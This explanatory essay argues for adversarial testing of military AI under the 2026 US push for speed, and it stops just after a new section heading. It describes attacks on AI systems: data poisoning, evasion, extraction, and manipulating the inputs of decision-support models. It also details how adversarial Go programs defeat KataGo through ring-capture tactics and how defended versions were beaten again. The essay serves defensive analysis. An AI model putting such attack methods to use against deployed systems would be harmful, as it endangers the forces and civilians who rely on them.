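# Adversary exploitation of untested military AI: the case for more testing under rivalry

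## How military AI is tested, and the dispute over speed

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognize objects, steer vehicles or advise commanders. Most of it learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Like any military equipment, it has to work against people who are trying to make it fail. An opposing force can use countermeasures, which are actions or devices meant to defeat a weapon or sensor. It can set out decoys (false targets), jam a radio link by drowning out the signal, spoof a receiver with a false signal that the receiver accepts as true, or tamper with the data from which a model learns. Armed forces look for such weaknesses through test and evaluation, in which they try out a system and judge whether it does what it is meant to do. Since January 2026, the leaders of the US Department of Defense, which now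 calls itself the Department of War, have pushed to field AI much faster because they say the country is in a race with its adversaries. This has sharpened a disagreement over what such a race implies for testing.

### Three kinds of military AI

Target recognition software labels what appears in camera pictures or radar returns, such as a tank, a truck or a missile launcher. Terminal guidance uses this kind of software aboard a weapon for the last stretch of its flight. In a familiar example from the war in Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone marks a vehicle on a video feed, and the drone's software then tracks the vehicle and steers into it, even if jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Designers added this software to counter jamming, which gave the other side a reason to look for another countermeasure, such as changing what the camera sees.

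Autonomous vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground robots that choose their own route or actions. The US Navy's experimental trimaran Sea Hunter has sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no resident crew. The Pentagon wants many more autonomous vehicles. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials aim to have a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots working by October 1, 2027. Autonomous vehicles need not carry weapons, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

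Decision-support systems gather information and propose assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. The newest ones rely on language models, programs that learn to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists a project named Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management and decision support. Its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Such a system needs no camera. It takes in reports, messages and databases, so an opponent who wanted to mislead it would do so through those sources.

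### Who tests, and what a test decides

Testing has two main stages, which overlap in practice. One is developmental testing, in which the contractor and government test teams check whether a system meets its specifications and look for faults while the design can still change. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies described one of the government bodies that do this work, the Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951 and tests aircraft, their electronics and their munitions.

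Machine learning makes this stage harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes older AI, built from rules that people wrote and can read, as "just software" for a tester. A model that learned from examples may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers, or billions in the case of language models, and few of them mean anything to a person inspecting them. Its outputs are hard to predict, can change with a small change of input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The department concluded that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that test teams cannot easily generalize from the cases they tried. For example, a model that recognizes a tank in forty photographs may miss one in the next.

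The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that can be tested, and supplementing trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for showing what a program can and cannot do. The department did not treat the difficulty as a reason to test less. It also named the fast pace at which developers change these systems as a separate complication, which matters for the policy described below.

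In operational testing, ordinary military users operate a system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, with other troops playing the opponent, to find out whether it would work in a war. Each service has an operational test agency for this, separate from the office that is buying the system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these agencies. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing. Hegseth cut the director's office sharply in 2025. Operational testing is needed in addition to laboratory testing because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) noted, technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance.

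*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's detailed rules for operational testing of AI. Some of them guard against models that perform well only on data they were trained on. Testers must keep an independent data set that the developers never see. It must share no items with the training data and must include unfamiliar conditions and possibly erroneous inputs. Other rules cover whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong.

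The manual also covers enemy attacks, but its requirements vary by type of test. When a model is tested by itself, testing "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. Live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and destroys its target, "must" include data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test a model), evasion (deceiving a working model), interrogation (questioning a system to draw information out of it) and extraction. So as of December 2024, the Pentagon's written rules already told testers to attack these systems as an enemy would.

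However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers target recognizers but not decision-support systems built on language models, the kind of AI that the 2026 strategy puts the most emphasis on spreading.

Test results go to the official who decides whether a program moves to its next phase, and that official may accept a known weakness. Federal law bars the largest weapons programs from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. Smaller purchases, which include a good deal of software, face no equally firm barrier. On paper, testing continues after fielding. The manual requires programs to say in advance what would trigger new tests after deployment, and it requires test organizations to support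 monitoring and a return to an earlier version if a fielded system does not work as intended.

A red team plays the opponent and tries to defeat a system before a real opponent does. Red-teaming can happen at either stage, and unlike in an ordinary trial, the red team picks the conditions least favorable to the system. All of this work is meant to produce assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will work as intended in its conditions of use. Under the manual, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the Pentagon's assurance strategies for AI, and the same office is responsible for speeding up adoption.

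### The policy of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the department's leaders a memorandum titled "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (Department of War, 2026). He described the military use of AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", concluded that "speed wins", and said the department should regard slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. His statement therefore fits language models better than missile seekers, but the memorandum does not limit it to language models.

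Test and evaluation appears under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", in a list with data sharing, contracting, hiring and Authorizations to Operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks). Hegseth ordered the elimination of "blockers to" these things, which could mean removing whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the policies that inhibit. His speech three days later has the same ambiguity, though on either reading he treats delay as the problem. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quoted him as saying that barriers to test and evaluation, among other things, "are now treated as operational risks".

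Two instructions in the memorandum matter most. The first requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion when it buys models. The guidebook had warned that rapid changes make test results hard to generalize. If testing takes longer than a month, the results will describe a model that the department is already using, or has perhaps already replaced.

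The second is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules set by the department rather than by Congress. The board therefore cannot waive the legal gate for major weapons programs. The AI-specific rules in the operational testing manual, such as the withheld data set and the live-fire attacks on the model, look like department policy, so the board can apparently waive them. The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who under the manual also assesses and approves the developmental test strategies of the largest programs under oversight. The same office is now responsible for both reviewing testing and waiving requirements.

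Hegseth also asked the department for monthly figures on deployment speed and cycle time, and said future funding would depend mainly on usage and mission impact. The unclassified text contains no comparable measure of how well a system holds up against an opponent. But one project, Swarm Forge, is to have elite units try out ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", which could amount to a form of red-teaming. He expected the department to gather feedback in the field and update its systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

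The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued on June 5, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and gave testing a more prominent place. It sets out four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must put in place "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and an opponent will try to push a system outside those conditions. Trump also asked for standardized test methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range.

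The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. A contract cannot bind a foreign military, so agencies must rely on "other means" to guard against adversaries. It is hard to see how an agency could know that it had met this requirement without trying to disable the system.

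Under the adoption pillar, the same agencies must eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The memorandum does not say which pillar takes priority when a model is ready but its testing is unfinished. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read the memorandum as a decisive shift to putting speed of adoption first, while Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also stressed the effort to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation.

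Much will depend on a third document, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how such weapons are developed, tested and used. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies if a hurried revision compressed testing. He also asked whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit autonomous-weapon incidents so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights abroad (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A rival could benefit from a malfunction in this way without winning any engagement.

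The military can approve systems faster without testing them less. In September Hegseth signed a memorandum on defenses against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also allows interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk, and requires each part of the military to accept test results that another part has already obtained. Most of the time saved would come from cutting paperwork and repeated reviews, which few people on either side of the dispute would defend.

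The two sides disagree about the testing that remains once the duplication is gone. One side argues that rivalry leaves a military less time for testing, because an opponent that fields its AI sooner gains an advantage while the slower force is still running trials. The other argues that more testing is needed under rivalry, because a capable opponent will look for the faults that the trials would have found.

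## The argument, premise by premise

People who argue that rivalry calls for more testing have usually done so in a sentence or two of a speech or report on another subject. Together their remarks form an argument, but several of these people were concerned with a somewhat different danger, and some of the best-known remarks support the argument less than they appear to.

### Who makes it

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2018 to 2020, comes closest to stating the argument plainly. At the April 2025 launch of a CNAS report on testing, he said that fielding AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China is "risky" because the military would find out in battle that its systems do not work as intended, and because "the adversary always gets a vote" and will try to counter them (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling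 Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Shanahan also said that AI could turn out "worse than not having AI in the first place". He was describing a system that nobody updates during a war, which goes stale while the enemy corrupts it, so the remark supports frequent updating at least as much as testing before fielding. In the same talk he suggested that qualified people in combat units might do some of the testing, since sending every update back to a central facility would not work "in the heat of war". He wants testing to continue through a system's whole life, but that does not mean he wants a longer wait before fielding.

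In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it, supplied some of the facts behind the argument. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* described AI systems as a new target for attack and said that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated protecting them as an afterthought. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The commission wanted permanent red teams for AI and suggested that many developers share them because so few people have the skills.

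Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, gave an earlier and gloomier version of the argument. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. He expected complex and opaque new technologies to produce accidents, emergent effects (behavior that appears only when systems interact) and sabotage. Only sabotage involves a rival, and he gave more space to accidents. He added that militaries should address loss of control at the design stage, because trying to counter it once they depend on a technology is extremely costly and perhaps impossible. His evidence was the insecurity of ordinary digital systems. Danzig does not advocate going slowly, however. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the department's rigid structure gives AI and cyber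 operations too little weight.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, came closest to reversing the case for speed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that accepting lower safety thresholds to keep ahead of China "may be precisely what disadvantages" the United States against China, since it leaves weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. But this is a small part of the paper, which is mostly about AI companies changing the meaning of safety engineering terms. Its evidence for the weaknesses comes largely from research into commercial models, such as work on stealing parts of a model or poisoning its training data. That research shows that the attacks are possible, but not how much a foreign military would gain from them.

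Shorter versions of this argument now appear regularly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* described China's rapid military adoption of AI and warned that the Pentagon could expose exploitable vulnerabilities by accelerating its own adoption without safeguards. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* applied the idea to decision support, warning that an adversary who subtly manipulated the AI behind intelligence analysis could make it miss important patterns, and that the analysts might not notice.

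### Accidents, law and trust

Advocates often mix the argument from rivalry with other good reasons to test military AI. Separating them helps because they have different implications for how much testing a race justifies.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that there was no AI arms race in the usual sense, citing an estimate that AI research and development took up about 0.7 percent of the American defense budget in fiscal year 2020. He worried that militaries would cut corners on testing, and so cause accidents, because they *believed* they were in a race. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a helicopter or a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers.

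No enemy was involved in that crash. Armed forces also tolerate many accidents. Scharre noted that accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of deaths among American servicemembers from 2006 to 2020. A commander might reasonably accept an AI system that fails once in a thousand uses, but not one that an enemy can make fail at will.

The remedies also differ. Scharre wanted states to encourage their rivals to test more, because an unsafe system in anyone's hands could start or widen a war by mistake. A state that cared only about exploitation would prefer its rivals to test badly. He quoted NSCAI's expectation that Russia and China would test their AI less rigorously than the United States before fielding it. Someone in favor of speed could take this as a reason to relax American standards too. That reasoning has some force for accidents, since both sides would then run similar risks, but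 much less for exploitation, because an army that neglects to test its own software may still be very good at breaking someone else's.

There is also a legal and ethical argument for testing. Khlaaf and Myers West gave the example of an Israeli algorithm that used data from nearby cell towers to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A lawyer would object to that algorithm even if no enemy ever tampered with it, and even if testing were shown to be a net military disadvantage, because the duty to protect civilians does not depend on military advantage.

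The argument from trust sounds more like a soldier's practical concern. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* predicted that if AI often failed to work as designed, leaders would not adopt it and operators would not use it. Josh Wallin of CNAS gave an example at the event where Shanahan spoke. A research program had built software that beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When the developers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard, the pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel maneuvers that had excited everyone in simulation.

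The trust argument is in some tension with the argument from rivalry. If operators refuse to use a poorly tested system, an enemy gains little by defeating it. The danger from a rival is greatest when users trust a system too much. NSCAI said that people are prone to trusting systems either too much or too little depending on context, so both arguments could hold for different systems, or for the same system in different years.

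### The six premises

In full, the argument from rivalry runs as follows:

1. Weakly tested AI has flaws that an opponent can trigger at will.
2. A capable rival will look for these flaws and use them.
3. The attacks work in combat, as well as in a laboratory.
4. The force comes to rely on the system, so that its failure does serious harm.
5. Testing finds and fixes enough of the flaws before the rival can use them.
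6. The delay costs less than the loss it avoids.

The first four premises show only that fielding weakly tested AI is dangerous. A military that accepted them could test more, but it could also keep an older system in reserve or not field the AI. The case for testing in particular depends on the last two premises, which its advocates have discussed least.

**An opponent can trigger some flaws** by arranging the circumstances that expose them, whereas ordinary defects show up in circumstances that nobody chose. A Belfer Center report on attacks against AI gave the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, described three RAND Corporation workshops with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. They identified a camp, which they named "Subversionists",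 whose main concern was that an enemy could trick or corrupt even very capable AI. They also said that in numerous demonstrations a small effort against machine-learning software had produced an outsized effect.

They also reported that some researchers consider this weakness pervasive in machine learning and expect it to persist for years. That strengthens the first premise but undermines the fifth. If every model of a certain kind has the weakness, testers can confirm it but not remove it. They could still tell users when not to rely on the model, or recommend a second sensor as a check, but that would help less than fixing the flaw.

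**A rival looks for the flaws.** A rival needs something to study to find a flaw, and AI that the military builds from commercial models is easier to study than a missile seeker. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argued that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems because they can learn from the publicly released models those systems are built on. This is a real possibility. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury.

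An outsider with the public model still lacks the military version's data, instructions and surrounding software, and an attack that works on the public model may fail on the military one. Geist and Lohn advised designers to assume that the enemy will get the algorithm and to design the system so that it stays secure even then, a principle they traced to a cryptographer writing in 1883. They added that an attacker who manipulates a system's inputs does not need access to the model.

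**Attacks that work in combat.** In a laboratory demonstration, the attacker controls things that it would not control in a war. A rival also might not bother to attack the AI. At the last RAND workshop, Geist and Lohn asked participants, most of whom worked on nuclear issues or policy, how they would stop an enemy that was using AI to track their mobile missile launchers. The participants suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network. They reached no consensus on attacking the AI itself, possibly because most did not know the technical details.

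This was a small group in 2017, and a military planner today would know more, but the suggestion is sensible. If rivals find it easier to blind the sensor than to fool the model, testing the model alone will miss that attack. Operational testing of the whole system would be more likely to find it.

**A force that relies on the system.** An international software standard cited by NSCAI says that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence in it need to be. Dependence can grow quickly. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, went from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Those figures measure habit more than dependence, though, since an officer who drafts routine memos with a chatbot can still write them without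 one. The usual precedent is reliance on digital networks, which CNAS (2016) said had made the American military both extraordinarily capable and extraordinarily vulnerable.

**Testing that finds and fixes enough.** Geist and Lohn wanted any AI involved in decisions about nuclear escalation to go through rigorous tests that include simulated attacks. But they wrote that such tests are fully effective only if the testers can imagine everything an adversary might try. They called this an "impossibly tall order", though one that every military system faces. The premise is therefore best read as a claim that testing finds and fixes enough flaws, not all of them.

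The kind of testing matters as well as the amount. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that what AI companies call red-teaming usually means probing a general-purpose model for harmful outputs, without considering what job the model will do or who will try to stop it. A commander might learn very little from six months of this about whether an enemy could mislead a targeting tool. The additional testing therefore has to be the kind in which someone plays the adversary.

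**Testing is worth the delay.** The Department of War strategy effectively contradicts this premise. According to The Decoder, the department wants to weigh risks as though the country were already at war, when a month's delay would do serious harm. Geist and Lohn pointed out that engineers developing a capability in peacetime may be able to keep improving it past the point when the military could first field it. Neither position settles the question, because the harm from delay and the benefit of testing both depend on the rival.

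### An illustrative model

A little algebra helps with that comparison. The model is only illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from measurement.

Suppose a military tests a system for T months and then fields it. The system is worth B if it works. If a rival exploits a serious flaw, the military loses L instead. Without testing, the chance of a serious flaw is q0, and testing reduces that chance at a rate k, so that after T months it is q0·e^(−kT). The rival exploits a flaw, if there is one, with probability x. Each month of delay costs c. The expected value of the system is then

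V(T) = B − q0·e^(−kT)·x·(B + L) − cT

The middle term contains B + L because, after a successful attack, the military suffers the loss L and also goes without the benefit B.

One more month of testing reduces the expected loss by about k·q0·e^(−kT)·x·(B + L), and it costs c. Early on, the reduction may be much larger than the cost, but it shrinks as testers find the flaws. The military should stop when the two are equal. Solving for T gives the best length of testing:

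T* = (1/k)·ln(k·q0·x·(B + L)/c)

If k·q0·x·(B + L) is less than c, the formula gives a negative number, which means even the first month of testing is not worth its cost.

The table uses k = 0.2, q0 = 0.6 and B = L = 10. With this k, each month of testing removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk, so the risk halves about every three and a half months. For different values of x and c, the table gives the best length of testing and compares the system's value after that much testing with its value after none.

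| Chance of exploitation (x) | Monthly cost of delay (c) | Best length of testing (T*) | Value with no testing | Value at T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 months | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 months | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 9.9 months | −0.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 months | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Against a rival that rarely exploits flaws (x = 0.2), testing hardly matters, since the best amount of it gains the military only 0.2. At x = 0.8 an untested system is barely worth having, and at x = 0.9 it is worse than having no system, so a version of Shanahan's remark does apply to skipped tests. In both cases, nine or ten months of testing recover more than half of the system's full value. So if rivalry raises x and nothing else, the advocates of testing are right by a wide margin.

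But rivalry probably raises c as well, as advocates of speed argue. In the last row, the rival is four times as likely to exploit a flaw as in the first row, but each month of delay also loses four times as much benefit, so the best length of testing returns to 2.4 months. With k and q0 fixed, rivalry lengthens the best testing period only if x·(B + L) grows by a larger factor than c does. If c rose above 1.92 while x stayed at 0.8, it would be best not to test at all. Each month of waiting would then lose about a fifth of the system's whole benefit, which seems a lot in peacetime but might not be in the middle of a war.

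So higher stakes alone do not help either side's argument much. If a confrontation with China doubled B, L and c together, T* would stay the same. Advocates of testing need to show that a capable rival makes exploitation more likely or more damaging by a larger factor than it makes waiting more harmful. This could happen through growing reliance on a system, which raises L. If L is 20 instead of 10, with x = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the best length of testing rises from 9.3 months to 11.3, and the untested system's value falls from 0.4 to −4.4.

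The results also depend on how good the testing is. Suppose that, of the 0.6 chance of a serious flaw, 0.2 comes from attacks that the testers would never think of. Testing can then reduce only the other 0.4. At x = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the best length of testing drops from 9.3 months to 7.3, and the system's value at the best length drops from 5.7 to 3.1. A capable rival might therefore justify *less* testing if its methods were strange enough, although hiring more inventive testers would be a better response. If testing removed only 3 percent of the risk each month, no amount of testing would be worth the delay.

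The model treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but a rival may choose which systems to attack after seeing how well the military tested them. It also assumes that all repairs happen before fielding. Being able to fix a system quickly in the field would lower L and weaken the case for a long wait.

Even so, under the model no single testing period would suit all military AI. At the same event as Shanahan, Wallin worried that the Pentagon would slow itself down by lumping everything together, and said that an AI tool for human resources should face very different tests from a weapon. For such a tool, x might be 0.02 and L might be 1. One month of testing against an enemy would then avoid an expected loss of less than 0.03 but cause a loss of 0.3 through delay, so the personnel office could have its software at once.

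## Why a good average test score does not protect against an opponent

The first premise is about failures an opponent causes deliberately, not failures that happen by chance. A target recognizer that scored 95 percent in trials may rarely fail by chance and still fail almost every time an opponent wants it to.

### Chance and choice

Suppose testers show a recognizer 100 images of tanks, picked at random from a large collection, and it labels 95 correctly. In the five it misses, the crew has put a tarpaulin over the turret. If about one tank in twenty in the collection has a tarpaulin, the recognizer will keep missing about one in twenty as long as crews don't change their habits. But an enemy who works out what the five images have in common can issue a tarpaulin to every crew, and the recognizer will then miss nearly every tank. The test score was correct for the original mix of images,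 but the enemy has changed that mix.

In symbols, the overall failure rate is

F = s·f₁ + (1 − s)·f₀

where s is the share of tanks with tarpaulins, f₁ is the failure rate on those tanks and f₀ is the failure rate on the rest. In the example s is 0.05, f₁ is 1 and f₀ is 0, so F is 5 percent. The testers' collection fixed s during the trial, but in a war the enemy sets it, and at s = 1 the failure rate is simply f₁.

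The same score can also come from less alarming cases. If the recognizer misses 60 percent of covered tanks and about 2 percent of the others, F is again 5 percent, and an enemy that covered every tank would escape recognition 60 percent of the time. If the five misses had five unrelated causes, such as dust on a lens or a damaged file, the enemy would have little to copy. Because the score is the same in each case, a tester can tell them apart only by examining the misses.

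*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned simplified poker by playing against themselves. It compared removing some of a program's legal actions at random with letting an adversary choose which to remove. The adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a game with 50 possible situations and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. War has far more possible situations, but extending the trend that far would be a guess.

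Even a perfect test score only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. Under the rule of three, a system with no failures in n independent trials has a failure rate of at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials the limit is 1 percent, because a system that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. Shorter runs prove much less. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against leading professionals, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such a record supports a win rate of only about 83 percent or better.

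The rule applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled from. Suppose a recognizer always fails in a condition that appears in one test image per thousand, and never fails otherwise. A random set of 300 images will contain no example of that condition about 74 percent of the time, so the recognizer will usually get a perfect score. The 1 percent limit will still be correct, because the average failure rate is 0.1 percent. But an enemy who can produce the condition at will can make the recognizer fail every time.

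Testing each condition separately helps, but it takes many trials. If testers spread 300 trials over 30 conditions, each condition gets ten, and ten clean trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent in every condition would take about 9,000 clean trials, which still would not cover a condition that nobody had listed.

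The average also does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose a force launches 100 identical drones and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. On average five will fail, and more than 15 will fail only about once in 27,000 attacks, so a commander can allow for failures by sending a few extra drones. If the failures instead come from one flaw in the software that every drone carries, all 100 could fail in one attack out of twenty and none in the other nineteen, and the average would still be five. This is called common-mode failure, in which many copies fail together because they share a flaw. Extra drones do not help because they have the same flaw, and an enemy who knows what triggers it can make the drones fail more often than one attack in twenty. Real drones would fall somewhere between these two cases, because they see a target from different angles and in different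 light.

### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest experiment on failures that an opponent seeks out comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then looks ahead. KataGo's strength depends largely on how many positions it examines before each move, counted in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

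Wang and colleagues trained a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It started from random play and faced copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It played weak early versions first and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. While looking ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

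The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It steered KataGo, playing without look-ahead, into passing while behind on points, and won 99.9 percent of its games. The researchers then wrote a fix that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the repaired program won all 1,000 of its games against this attacker. By the rule of three, that puts its failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only against that opponent. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, the new attacker won all 1,048 games.

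The new attacker also beat KataGo when KataGo used look-ahead. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which one move can take over an hour on expensive home hardware. More look-ahead lowered the attacker's win rate but did not remove the flaw. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time. Training the attacker took about a million games and 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 percent, already won 94 percent of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

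In the games the attacker wins, it opens badly, and within ten moves KataGo's estimate of its own chances is above 90 percent. The attacker then places a small group of stones that appears dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimate typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

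KataGo's developer suggested that networks like this one misjudge groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in normal play, so KataGo got little practice with them in tens of millions of games against itself. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns more generally that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data, which is consistent with KataGo's confidence.

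Weak human players beat the attacker because it never learned to play Go well. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a beginner. Its strategy works against an opponent that ignores a threatened ring, which people don't do. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human novices beat the attacker. An average score places players on a single scale of strength, and no such scale can describe all three results.

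A human can also use the trick. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot run by other people. He still won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a huge advantage. For comparison, *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 when he was given two free stones. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quoted him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The 2026 program had much more training, some of it aimed at this trick, so the two results are not directly comparable.

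### Defended versions and other programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own. In one, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

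| Defense | How the new attacker won | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gave up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
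| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, final-round attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did some good. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won almost none at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same. After the nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 42 percent of its games against a program using 65,536 visits. To a person, the new rings were barely different from the old ones. How far such training helps outside Go is a separate question, but any test of a defense has to include an attacker trained after the defense was finished.

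Programs from different developers also shared the flaw. Without any further training, the attacker from the first experiment won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. People using the trick by hand have beaten both, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled finding the weakness in other programs when he first learned of it around 2020 or 2021. Because the transformer had it too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that it came from training a program against itself. A force that bought its drones from three companies might likewise gain less protection than it expected if all three had trained their software in the same way.

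Agents for games other than Go can also be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that an opponent trained to exploit *Street Fighter* agents eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, regardless of how they were trained, although training with two learning players made them harder to exploit. Outside games, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) used software agents to attack and defend a humanoid robot. Without an attack, the robot reached its goal in all 16 runs, which suggests a failure rate of no more than about 17 percent. When agents attacked the undefended robot, 30 of 40 runs went wrong. However, the attackers had a great deal of access, since they could falsify the robot's sensor readings and inject motor commands.

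### A rival with fewer tries

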